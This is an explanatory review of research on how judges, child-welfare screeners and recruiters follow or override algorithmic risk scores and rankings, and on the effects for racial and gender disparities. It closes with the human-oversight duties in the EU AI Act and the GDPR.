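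Finally, people respond differently depending on how the advice is presented. In their second 2019 study, Green and Chen randomly assigned 1,156 people to different ways of judging defendants. When the score appeared next to the defendant's description, as is usual, participants' estimates relative to the score were 2.3 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. When participants made their own estimate before seeing the score and could then revise it, the gap was 0.6 points and their estimates were more accurate.

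Telling participants after each prediction what the defendant had done widened the gap to 4.1 points. It also made them less accurate, apparently because many began to guess 0% or 100% once they saw that each case either ended in trouble or didn't. No display, including the one that worked best, enabled participants to judge how accurate the score was.

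## What happens to disparities when professionals can override an algorithm?

In most laboratory studies of biased advice, participants had no information about a person that could show the software was wrong. Professionals sometimes do. A recruiter may phone an applicant and learn that he spent the gap in his CV caring for his father, information unavailable to the software. If she uses it, her decision may be better than the recommendation. But being able to override the recommendation also lets her act on her prejudices, and workplace records rarely show which she did.

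### How researchers judge an override

Suppose hiring software recommends an immigrant and the recruiter rejects him. To judge this override, researchers need the recommendation and the decision, which are usually on file. They also need to know what information the software and the recruiter each had, and the recruiter's is harder to recover because recruiters don't write down everything they notice. Finally, they need to know how well he would have done the job, which nobody can observe because he wasn't hired.

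Courts have the same problem. An algorithm may predict whether a defendant will commit pretrial misconduct, meaning that he will miss his trial or be arrested again if the judge releases him. If the judge detains him, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. Looking only at released defendants is misleading, because a judge who releases only the safest people will see little misconduct even if many of those he detained were also safe.

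Economists can estimate the missing outcomes when courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Each judge then receives similar defendants, but some judges release more of them. Here is an invented example in which each judge sees 1,000 defendants:

| | Released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 700 | 70 (10%) |
| Average judge | 800 | 96 (12%) |
| Lenient judge | 900 | 126 (14%) |
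| Nobody detained (estimate) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

The last row assumes that the rate keeps rising by two points for every 100 extra releases. On that assumption, 160 of the strict judge's 1,000 defendants would have committed misconduct if all had been released. She released 70 of them, so the other 90 were among the 300 people she detained. If the software had recommended releasing everyone, her 300 overrides would have prevented 90 cases of misconduct, compared with about 48 if she had detained 300 people at random. Detaining the 300 people with the highest risk scores might have prevented more than 90.

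Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used the random assignment of judges in this way in New York City and found that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants remained after allowing for differences in misconduct risk. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* applies similar methods to a machine-learning algorithm for the same city. Although its training data did not include race, the algorithm recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. We therefore cannot assume that following such an algorithm is fair or that overriding it is unfair.

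### Bail in Kentucky

After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge decides by phone, often within minutes, whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. In 2011 a court officer could tell the judge whether the defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk on a 12-question checklist. That June, a new law began recommending release without money bail for all defendants rated low or moderate risk. A judge could override this recommendation by giving the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

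Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction, since the checklist stayed the same. About 90% of defendants qualified for the recommendation, but before the law took effect, judges released only 32% of defendants without money bail. Afterward, that rate rose by 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation.

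Part of this rise could have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk ratings, which the law now required them to consider. To allow for this, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off for high risk, before and after the law. The recommendation alone raised the rate of release without money bail by about 5 or 6 percentage points, from a base of 16%.

Albright argues that this happened because the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a defendant commits a crime after release, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended releasing him. The study did not measure misconduct, so it cannot show whether the judges' decisions became more accurate.

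Albright's 2025 paper does not examine racial gaps either, but other research on the same law does. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the evidence, the reform increased racial disparities in release because judges ignored the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. However, Megan Stevenson's 2018 study, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for trends that differed across the state.

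A gap can arise this way even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose judges in one county follow the recommendation for 60% of defendants of either race, and judges in another follow it for 40%. The first county has 90 white and 10 Black defendants, and the second has 50 of each. Across both counties, 53% of white defendants benefit ((54 + 20)/140) but only 43% of Black defendants do ((6 + 20)/60). Training judges to treat the races alike would not close this gap, because they already do. The state would have to find out why judges in the second county so often reject the recommendation.

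### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. A low score came with a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison, such as probation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the scores but also systematically departed from the recommendations. As a result, the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

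The 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* compares defendants who scored just low enough for a lenient recommendation with those who narrowly missed it. The first group was six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges gave an alternative sentence to fewer than half of the defendants for whom the score recommended one. To measure the overall effect, the researchers compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the scores were introduced. They found that judges sent fewer low-risk people and more high-risk people to prison, so the total stayed about the same.

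In principle, that exchange should have reduced crime, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason may be that the score predicts reoffending poorly. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports that, given one person who reoffended and one who did not, the score ranks the reoffender as riskier 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The researchers' more complex model, which used additional information including race, reached only 59%.

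Another reason is that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the score rated as high risk. Young people's chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older people's; it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. These overrides were mistakes if the only aim was to predict crime. But many judges consider young people less blameworthy, and a risk score does not measure blame. An override can therefore be less accurate about future crime while serving another legitimate aim of sentencing.

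The scores had no detectable effect on racial gaps across the state, but the estimates are imprecise. In the appendix's analysis of six years of data, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on Black defendants' relative sentences runs from about 2% shorter to 15% longer. Racial gaps widened in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges gave them harsher sentences than they gave white defendants with the same score.

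The appendix also finds that Black defendants' sentences were about 12% longer among defendants who had the same risk score, the same sentence recommended by the ordinary guidelines and the same judge. Virginia's judges had racial gaps in sentencing even without the tool, so this does not show that selective overrides caused the difference. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a later study of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia, which found that the recommendations kept more low-risk people out of jail but that judges still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. That finding does not show that selective overrides were the cause either.

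### Most judges' overrides are worse than the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined more directly whether judges improve on the software, using a bail system in which judges could override a risk score. Because judges were randomly assigned, the researchers could estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. They then compared each judge's decisions with those the algorithm would have made if it had released the same number of people.

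Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed it in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. They also reacted less to dramatic events. Judges in general became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime.

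If most overrides are poor, following the algorithm more often should help. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, which compared judges who often followed recommendations with judges who rarely did. Racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed the recommendations more often, and reoffending was not significantly different.

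This is consistent with the Virginia results, where gaps widened in the most responsive courts, because the effect depends on whether the software's recommendations are less unequal than the judges' own decisions. Stevenson and Doleac's simulations suggest that racial gaps might have grown slightly if Virginia's judges had always followed the software, though that estimate was not robust.

### Screening calls about children

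Results from child protection are more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible abuse or neglect decide which families the agency should investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 based on public records. They also know what the caller said, which the score is not based on.

A technical fault gave some families the wrong score, which created an unplanned test of whether workers could spot errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores workers saw with the correct ones. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

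The study did not measure whether these overrides reduced racial gaps. A technical fault may also be easier to notice than a bias. A worker has good reason to doubt a very low score for a family with a long history of serious reports. But if scores are slightly too high for every Black family, each one may look plausible.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated that the same agency's algorithm alone would have selected Black children for investigation 20 percentage points more often than white children. The workers' actual decisions reduced this gap to 9 points. In interviews, workers said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations.

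County officials objected that this comparison was hypothetical because the tool never makes decisions alone. To calculate what it would have done, researchers have to choose a score above which it would automatically start an investigation, and this choice affects the result. Suppose 60% of Black children and 40% of white children score above 10, while 12% and 8% score above 18. The gap is 20 percentage points with a cut-off of 10 but only 4 with a cut-off of 18. The ratio is 1.5 in both cases, so researchers also have to decide whether to report differences or ratios. The county later supplied revised data, and the researchers' main finding held when they repeated the analysis.

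A smaller racial gap in investigations is not necessarily fairer. The workers removed most of an unjustified gap if Black and white children in these calls were in equal danger, but they may have missed some children who needed help if the danger differed. Researchers often check this against later events, such as whether the agency removed a child from home, but those events also depend on the agency's own decisions. Cheng and colleagues' results were less clear for accuracy than for the racial gap.

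*Better Together?*, a randomised trial by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, avoids several of these problems. The researchers randomised whether the teams screening calls in a Colorado county saw each case's risk score. They measured harm partly by counting children's hospital visits for injuries, which hospitals record whether or not the agency investigates. When teams could see the score, fewer children suffered such injuries, and racial disparities in contact with the agency narrowed.

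The trial is the strongest evidence in this field that professionals and software together can do better than professionals alone. But it compared teams with and without a score, so it does not isolate the effect of the overrides. To measure that effect, the county would also have needed a group of cases that the algorithm decided alone, which few people would accept when children's safety is at stake.

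### Recruiters and ranked candidates

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about vacancies. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates that they can use or skip. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months.

They divided women's chance of selection by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances. With a ratio of 0.8, recruiters who contacted 10 of every 1,000 men in the database would contact 8 of every 1,000 women. To judge the software alone, the researchers took as many of its top candidates for each job as recruiters had contacted.

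| Candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The software's top candidates | 0.70 |
| People recruiters contacted after skipping the list | 0.81 |
| People recruiters contacted after checking the list | 0.85 |
| – those they chose from the list | 0.79 |
| – those they found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and software together produced the fairest results. But the advantage over recruiters working alone is only 0.04, and recruiters chose when to use the software's list, often based on the industry and the difficulty of the job. The software's top candidates also included relatively more women in the jobs where recruiters checked the list (0.71) than in those where they skipped it (about 0.68, judging from the published averages). Much of the 0.04 could therefore reflect differences between the jobs.

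There is better evidence that recruiters improved on the software. In the jobs where they checked the list, the ratio was 0.71 among its top candidates and 0.79 among the people they contacted from it. Differences between jobs cannot explain this increase. It is unclear whether recruiters were deliberately favouring women, because the search results hid names, photographs and sex. The software may have learned from recruiters' choices before 2021, when they could still see these details.

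The ratio can also fall below 1 without discrimination, because it compares the people contacted with everyone who had an available CV, including those without the right qualifications. If many vacancies were for electricians, an occupation in which most CVs belong to men, even a fair recruiter would contact fewer women. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired, so the only measure of quality is whether the people contacted were interested. More equal lists did not get fewer positive replies.

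Recruiters can also use software to correct their own bias, as happened in a field experiment reported in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024). The researchers advertised a real web developer job and asked technology workers to assess the applications. They randomly varied whether the assessors saw applicants' names and whether they saw scores from a commercial AI recruitment tool.

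When assessors saw names but no AI scores, they rated women substantially lower than men. When names were hidden, they rated both equally, which suggests that the gap came from knowing the applicant's sex. The gap also closed when assessors saw both names and AI scores. An employer that cannot hide names might therefore get a similar benefit from giving recruiters an independent score.

If the tool had marked women down, showing its scores might have preserved or widened the gap. Avery and colleagues calculate that the whole process, including who chose to apply, would have produced less gender diversity than recruitment without AI only if the tool had been substantially biased against women. The assessors did not have to work with the people they chose, and the experiment did not test whether their ratings predicted job performance.

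### When do overrides help?

*Extra relevant information* has the best support. The call screeners in Pennsylvania knew what the caller had said, and the most successful bail judges seemed to use facts that the algorithm lacked. Information helps only if it is new and relevant. If the software has already considered an applicant's career gap, a recruiter who marks the applicant down for it counts the gap twice. Participants in Green and Chen's experiment probably made the same mistake with defendants' earlier convictions. Requiring recruiters to name the fact behind an override would make this mistake easier to spot.

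More time may help too. At Jobindex, women were better represented among the people recruiters contacted than among those whose details they had only seen, which Kaya and Bogers attribute to closer attention. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) notes that snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow, deliberate ones. But laboratory research has found that simply making people wait does not reliably make them fairer. Extra time is probably most useful when recruiters spend it checking something, such as whether a foreign qualification meets the job's requirements.

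Professionals also need feedback on their overrides, but many get distorted feedback. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, a bail judge's mistake becomes visible only if he releases someone who then commits a crime or misses the trial. If he detains someone who would have behaved well, nobody finds out. A judge who learns only from visible mistakes will tend to become harsher, and he may override lenient recommendations more often without getting better at identifying dangerous people. Similarly, a recruiter hears about hires who did badly but not about rejected applicants who would have done well.

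In some workplaces, the effect of discretion also depends on who uses it. A few bail judges improved on the algorithm although most did worse, so a court that looked only at the average would miss some overrides worth keeping. It might gain a lot by finding out which judges' overrides are accurate. At Jobindex, by contrast, differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in how equally they treated men and women, perhaps because they all used the same search system. An employer there would gain little by singling out the best recruiters.

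Two of the studies randomly varied whether people saw the software's scores. But none randomly varied whether professionals had relevant facts that the software lacked, how much time they had or what feedback they received, so the case for these conditions relies on inference and on comparisons between different people and workplaces. For example, the call screeners in Pennsylvania had more information about each case than Kentucky's bail judges, but they also did a different job with a different algorithm.

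## Can human overseers be made better at countering bias?

If recruiters pass on their software's bias, their employer can try to make them better overseers by making them aware of their own bias, telling them about the software's bias, or changing what they see and when. Researchers have tried versions of all three remedies on people using an algorithm.

A good remedy has to help people tell biased recommendations from sound ones, not just make them distrust the software. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are sound and 20 are biased. An ideal overseer would reject only the 20 biased ones. A recruiter who becomes suspicious and rejects half of all the recommendations at random removes about 10 biased ones but also loses about 40 sound ones.

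### Taking a bias test first

In the American hiring experiment where participants mostly reproduced the software's racial bias, Wilson and colleagues randomly varied whether people took an Implicit Association Test before or after screening the CVs. The test took about five minutes and measured how strongly people associated race with social status. News reports have often described the result as a 13% cut in bias, but the actual finding was narrower.

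People who screened the CVs first favoured white applicants more for high-status jobs than for low-status ones. Among those who took the test first, this difference shrank or reversed. The interaction between task order and job status was statistically significant (p = 0.006), so the order seems to have affected screening differently for the two kinds of job. But none of the follow-up comparisons between individual conditions was significant, which can happen when a remedy has opposite effects in two conditions and neither effect is large enough to be significant on its own.

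The 13% comes from those uncertain comparisons. For high-status jobs, participants who took the test first were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black applicants over white ones, and the figure for Hispanic applicants was almost the same. For Asian applicants, the change was in low-status jobs, where participants who took the test first were about 13 points less likely to favour them. All three changes go against common stereotypes about who does which job.

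Choosing people who don't fit a stereotype is different from resisting the software. When the software moderately favoured white applicants for high-status jobs, participants favoured them in 75% of decisions, and a 13-point shift would bring that closer to equal treatment, at 62%. When the software moderately favoured the other applicants, participants favoured white ones in only 25% of decisions, so the same shift would increase the imbalance by taking that figure to 12%. Wilson and colleagues report no significant interaction between task order and the software's advice, so there is no sign that the test made people rely on the advice less.

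Participants' IAT scores did not predict their choices, so the test may simply have reminded everyone of the stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that other reminders might work as well. Italian teachers did change their grading after learning their IAT results, but they had no algorithm to follow.

### A chart of the algorithm's bias

An employer could show people the software's bias instead of telling them about their own. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans to decide whether to grant prisoners parole. Half the participants were Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women. The cases came from real criminal records in Florida, but the researchers attached each criminal history to a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. Differences in criminal history therefore could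 not explain any difference in how participants treated the groups.

Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how strongly the AI was biased between ethnic groups and how much each piece of information contributed to the bias. Daish and colleagues then calculated the gap in each participant's accuracy between the two groups, regardless of which group's cases were decided more accurately. The gaps were largest when people decided alone and smallest when they saw the chart, and the researchers conclude that the chart made decisions fairer.

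However, participants decided 8 cases alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. Such gaps shrink as the number of cases grows, even if nobody is biased. With 8 cases, a participant judges four men and four women. If he happens to get three of the men and two of the women right, his gap is 25 points. With 32 cases, one extra mistake adds only about 6 points.

We can calculate how large a gap to expect from luck alone. Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. If an unbiased person has a 60% chance of being right about each of *n* people in two groups, the average gap is approximately

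0.8 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / *n*).

This gives 28, 20 and 14 percentage points for groups of 4, 8 and 16 people. The exact binomial figures, which Daish and colleagues do not report, are slightly lower and appear in the last row:

| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Observed accuracy gap, men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Observed accuracy gap, Black and white | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
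| Gap expected from chance alone | 26.7 | 19.2 | 13.7 |

Chance alone would produce gaps at least as large as nearly all of those observed, and a similar decline from left to right. The observed gaps can be smaller than the calculation predicts because half the people in each group reoffended. Someone who granted parole to everyone would therefore be right exactly half the time for both groups, leaving no gap.

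Daish and colleagues report that they ran a simulation before the experiment and found that the extra variability from the different numbers of questions was not significant. That is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. They could settle this with their existing data by drawing a balanced set of eight cases from each condition and comparing the gaps again.

Other results also give little reason to think the chart improved oversight. Participants agreed with the AI 59% of the time without the chart and 57% with it, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.305). Using the chart more skilfully could not have helped them much, because the researchers generated its contents at random and paired them evenly with good and bad recommendations. Participants also found the system significantly harder to use with the chart.

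### Telling people which group loses out

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) gave people more useful information about the bias but kept the number of cases the same. They asked 350 Americans to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, in two rounds of ten applicants each. In each round, the software predicted that three of the five men would repay on time, but only two of the five women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw only the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college and so acted as a proxy for gender.

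Between the rounds, the researchers told everyone that the software had approved women at about two-thirds of the rate for men, and that the ratio should be at least 80%. Participants therefore knew the direction and size of the bias, which they needed to know to correct it. The correction was also small, since someone who otherwise followed every recommendation could equalize the approval rates by approving one more woman.

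This information alone did not significantly change people's decisions. Some of the participants who saw universities also learned which ones were associated with women. They became more likely to call the software unfair, but their decisions were no more equal than before. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these participants still didn't know which individual predictions to overturn.

The results were better for participants who also had a chart showing how each fact about an applicant influenced the prediction. Among those who saw universities, disclosing the bias made people more aware of the unfairness and their decisions more equal. Among those who saw gender, people approved more women after the disclosure, but the ratio of women's to men's approval rates did not improve significantly.

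Some of the improvement may have another cause, because everyone received a disclosure and no group did a second round without one. All participants had also just answered a question about whether the software treated men and women fairly, which is a strong hint.

Approving men and women more equally did not necessarily make decisions more accurate either. To create a biased program, the researchers had assigned genders so that women in the data repaid late more often than men. When participants who saw gender approved more women, they rejected fewer women who would have repaid on time but accepted more who would not, and their overall accuracy did not detectably change. Similarly, if an employer disclosed only the approval rates for two groups, recruiters could equalise the rates without getting any better at recognising whom the software had underrated.

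### Explaining individual recommendations

The first round of the loan experiment, before participants had heard about the bias, casts doubt on designers' common hope that explanations will help people catch unfair recommendations. Participants who saw a chart showing that gender had counted against an applicant were more likely to recognise that the software was unfair, yet they approved fewer women than participants without a chart. Those whose chart showed universities were no more aware of unfairness, and they also approved fewer women. Goyal and colleagues think explanations may help people rationalise a biased prediction instead of challenging it.

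Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, looked more closely at which recommendations people reject. They asked 600 members of the public to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a small bonus for every right answer. Software recommended an answer for each biography, and eight of its recommendations were right. In the other six, it labeled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

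Everyone saw the same recommendations. One group got no explanation, one saw words associated with gender highlighted, and one saw words relevant to the job highlighted. People were right 59% of the time without an explanation, 58% with the gender-associated words highlighted, and 57% with the job-relevant words highlighted. These differences were not significant.

The explanations did change the gender gap in mistakes. Without an explanation, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers but only 22% of the men, a gap of 19.3 percentage points. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap to 9.7 points, while highlighting job-related words widened it.

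A gap can narrow in this way without anyone becoming better at spotting errors. An overseer who follows every recommendation mistakes three of the four women professors for teachers (75%) and none of the three men. Suppose the gendered words make her suspicious, and she overrides two of the six recommendations that call a woman a teacher. If one of those women is a professor and the other is a teacher, she has corrected one mistake and made another. She is still right about eight of the 14 people, but the gap in error rates between women and men professors has fallen from 75 percentage points to 50.

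Participants who saw gendered words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation than those who saw job-related words, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's University of Texas article about the study. The extra overrides were no more accurate. Among participants who saw explanations, those who considered the software least fair rejected 52% of its recommendations, while those who considered it fairest rejected 31%. Those who rejected more were no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

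Spreading mistakes more evenly may have some value, even if their number stays the same. But explanations do this unreliably, because the effect depended on which words the researchers highlighted. Participants rated the software as much fairer when the highlighted words were job-related, although its recommendations were identical. A vendor could therefore win recruiters' trust by choosing what to highlight, without making the software less biased.

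### Learning from poor advice

Recruiters who use the same software for months might discover its faults for themselves. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025), in *Advised by an Algorithm*, tested how people learn about a consistently poor adviser. Participants estimated the number of dots in 16 pictures, each containing about 900 to 3,100 dots. For each picture, they guessed, saw an algorithm's estimate, and guessed again. The algorithm counted the dots near the edges and assumed the rest of the picture was equally dense. Since the dots were denser in the middle, its estimates were far too low.

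The researchers randomly divided 1,263 people into four groups. One received no help, one saw how the algorithm took its samples, one learned the true number after each round, and one received both kinds of information.

| Information | Followed the algorithm less? | Guessed more accurately? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Yes | No, and possibly less accurately |
| True number after each round | Yes | Yes |
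| Both | Yes, most of all | No |

The explanation seems to have helped people see that the estimate was wrong without helping them find a better one. The true number gave them a reference point for the next picture. If the last picture contained 2,000 dots and the next looks slightly fuller, 2,200 is a sensible guess whatever the algorithm suggests. Some of the improvement may have come from learning about the pictures rather than learning to judge the algorithm. It is less clear why adding an explanation cancelled the benefit. Biermann and colleagues suspect that it confused or annoyed some participants.

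Another 302 people received both kinds of information but saw two kinds of picture in turn. In half the rounds, the dots were evenly spread and the algorithm's estimates were good. People followed the algorithm more closely in those rounds, so they did not reject it altogether after seeing it fail. Overseers need this kind of selective trust, but the cue here was unusually clear, since anyone could see whether the dots were bunched in the middle.

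An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, claimed that people do not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even with an explanation and several rounds of practice. The dots experiment supports this for explanations, but not for feedback.

Feedback is much harder to provide in hiring, where it covers only the people hired and arrives months later. It can also mislead, as it did when Green and Chen told participants what each defendant had gone on to do. One defendant's behaviour is very little evidence of whether a 30% risk was the right estimate, whereas the exact number of dots in a picture shows how far off a guess was.

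Without feedback, long experience with biased software may make people more biased. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that a biased algorithm made participants more biased by about as much as an accurate one made them more accurate. But participants thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one. A recruiter who is confident that the software's bias hasn't influenced her may therefore be mistaken.

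### Deciding before seeing the advice

An employer can also make recruiters record their own choice before the software's recommendation appears. This structures the decision instead of trying to improve the recruiter. The best evidence comes from Green and Chen's second experiment, where this order narrowed the racial gap in risk estimates and made the estimates more accurate.

Deciding first probably helps because people have to consider the evidence before they know what the software recommends. They may then give the recommendation less weight, which makes the result fairer only if they are less biased than the software.

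People do not always stick to a choice they have recorded. Everyone in the dots experiment guessed before seeing the advice, and many still moved a long way towards an estimate that was badly wrong. They had little confidence in their first guesses, which varied widely. A recruiter choosing among applicants who seem equally good may be just as easy to sway. No group saw the advice before guessing, so the experiment cannot show whether guessing first reduced its influence.

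A record of first choices is useful in itself because it lets an employer see what the software changes. Suppose that natives and immigrants are equally qualified and that, over several hundred applications, natives make up 50% of a recruiter's first choices, 60% of the software's recommendations and 58% of her final choices. The advice has moved her choices eight-tenths of the way towards the software's recommendations. If natives had instead made up 70% of her first choices, the employer would know that the problem began with the recruiter. An employer who saw only her final choices could not tell the two cases apart.

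Many employers use ranking software so that nobody has to read 200 applications, and a recruiter who must judge them all first saves no time. An employer could instead ask for first decisions on a random sample of applications. This would give it the record, but any improvement in fairness would probably be limited to the sample. If the recruiter has used the software for a long time, her first choices could also come to resemble the software's.

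### Seeing one's own bias in an algorithm

People notice bias more easily in others than in themselves, and software can make use of this. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024), participants made decisions, then judged how biased they were. They also judged the decisions of algorithms trained on those decisions. Participants saw more bias by age, gender and race in the algorithms' decisions than in their own.

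Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* reports that in some of the experiments, researchers showed people their own ratings and falsely told them that an algorithm had produced them. Participants still saw more bias in the ratings when they believed this, so the effect did not arise simply because the algorithms had exaggerated the bias. The effect also appeared among women and Black participants, and when people could earn money by matching the judgement of someone else who had seen the same decisions. People saw about as much bias in an algorithm trained on their decisions as in the decisions of another person.

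*People see more of their biases in algorithms* also reports that participants were more likely to correct decisions for bias when they believed an algorithm had made them. An employer could use this by training a simple model on a recruiter's past choices and asking her to review the model's selections. This wouldn't require deceiving her, since the model really would be imitating her. The employer would need many of her past decisions, though, because a model trained on a few dozen would mostly reproduce chance patterns.

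People who are more willing to correct a decision may still correct it by the wrong amount. A recruiter who sees that a model of her choices favours natives still has to work out by how much, and she could overcorrect. It would be more valuable to test whether she chooses more fairly when she next makes hiring decisions herself.

People may be able to see bias in software when they look for it but miss it when they are busy with something else. That could explain why these results differ from those of the American hiring experiment, where people mostly went along with a biased algorithm. Celiktutan and colleagues asked people to judge whether decisions were biased. In the hiring experiment, Wilson and colleagues told participants that the study was about efficiency and whether the AI's recommendations resembled people's, and gave them four minutes to choose.

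### From noticing to correcting

Whether people look for bias may depend on whom it harms. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach let participants edit scores from software that favoured either German or Turkish applicants. Participants with more positive attitudes towards the applicants seemed more likely to notice the bias, and corrected it more. Those who did not notice it also edited scores, but only as they would with software that made random mistakes. If this holds among recruiters, those who care least about a group will be the least likely to correct software's bias against it.

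Most of these experiments used members of the public in short online tasks. Professionals may know more about the decision, but they also have other priorities. In the European experiment, human resources and banking staff made choices biased against women and Italians despite a warning about the discriminatory system. Everyone who used that system received the warning, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without it.

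Interviews with some of the participants suggest why a warning might not be enough. According to the European Commission's report on the experiment, they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and needed guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment had paid them for choosing productive applicants and reliable borrowers, much as a real employer would. A recruiter in that position may notice that the software ranks immigrants too low but leave the ranking alone because nobody has told her that correcting it is part of her job.

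## What should rules on human oversight require?

The European Union's AI Act will require employers that use ranking software to assign competent people to oversee it. The Act's strictest rules cover *high-risk* systems, a category that includes most software for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement.

### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 applies to *providers*, the companies that develop a system. They must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

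- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for problems
- "remain aware" of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists separate duties for *deployers*, the organisations that use a system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. An employer that deletes its logs after six months may lose the software's recommendations before it finds out how well its new staff perform.

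Article 14 names only one human bias, automation bias. It doesn't mention recruiters who reject good advice or override the software to favour natives. Neither article expressly requires anyone to measure whether oversight makes outcomes fairer.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| High-risk systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply |
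|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and other listed uses | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by then | Only if their design changes significantly |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for existing systems covers every copy of a model, including copies not yet sold. An employer could buy a ranking program in 2029 and owe none of these duties if the same model first went on sale before December 2027 and its design had not changed significantly. National Law Review nevertheless warns organisations not to treat the delay as a general pause in European AI regulation.

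The same regulation weakened a duty that was already in force. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. The regulation also made audits easier by letting deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, though they have no obligation to look for it. They may use sensitive data only if other data would not be enough, and they must protect it and delete it afterwards.

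Article 22 of the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they affect someone legally or in a similarly serious way. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, says there are exceptions, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those cases, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

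Having a person sign off on a decision does not necessarily take it outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) conclude in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a company could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

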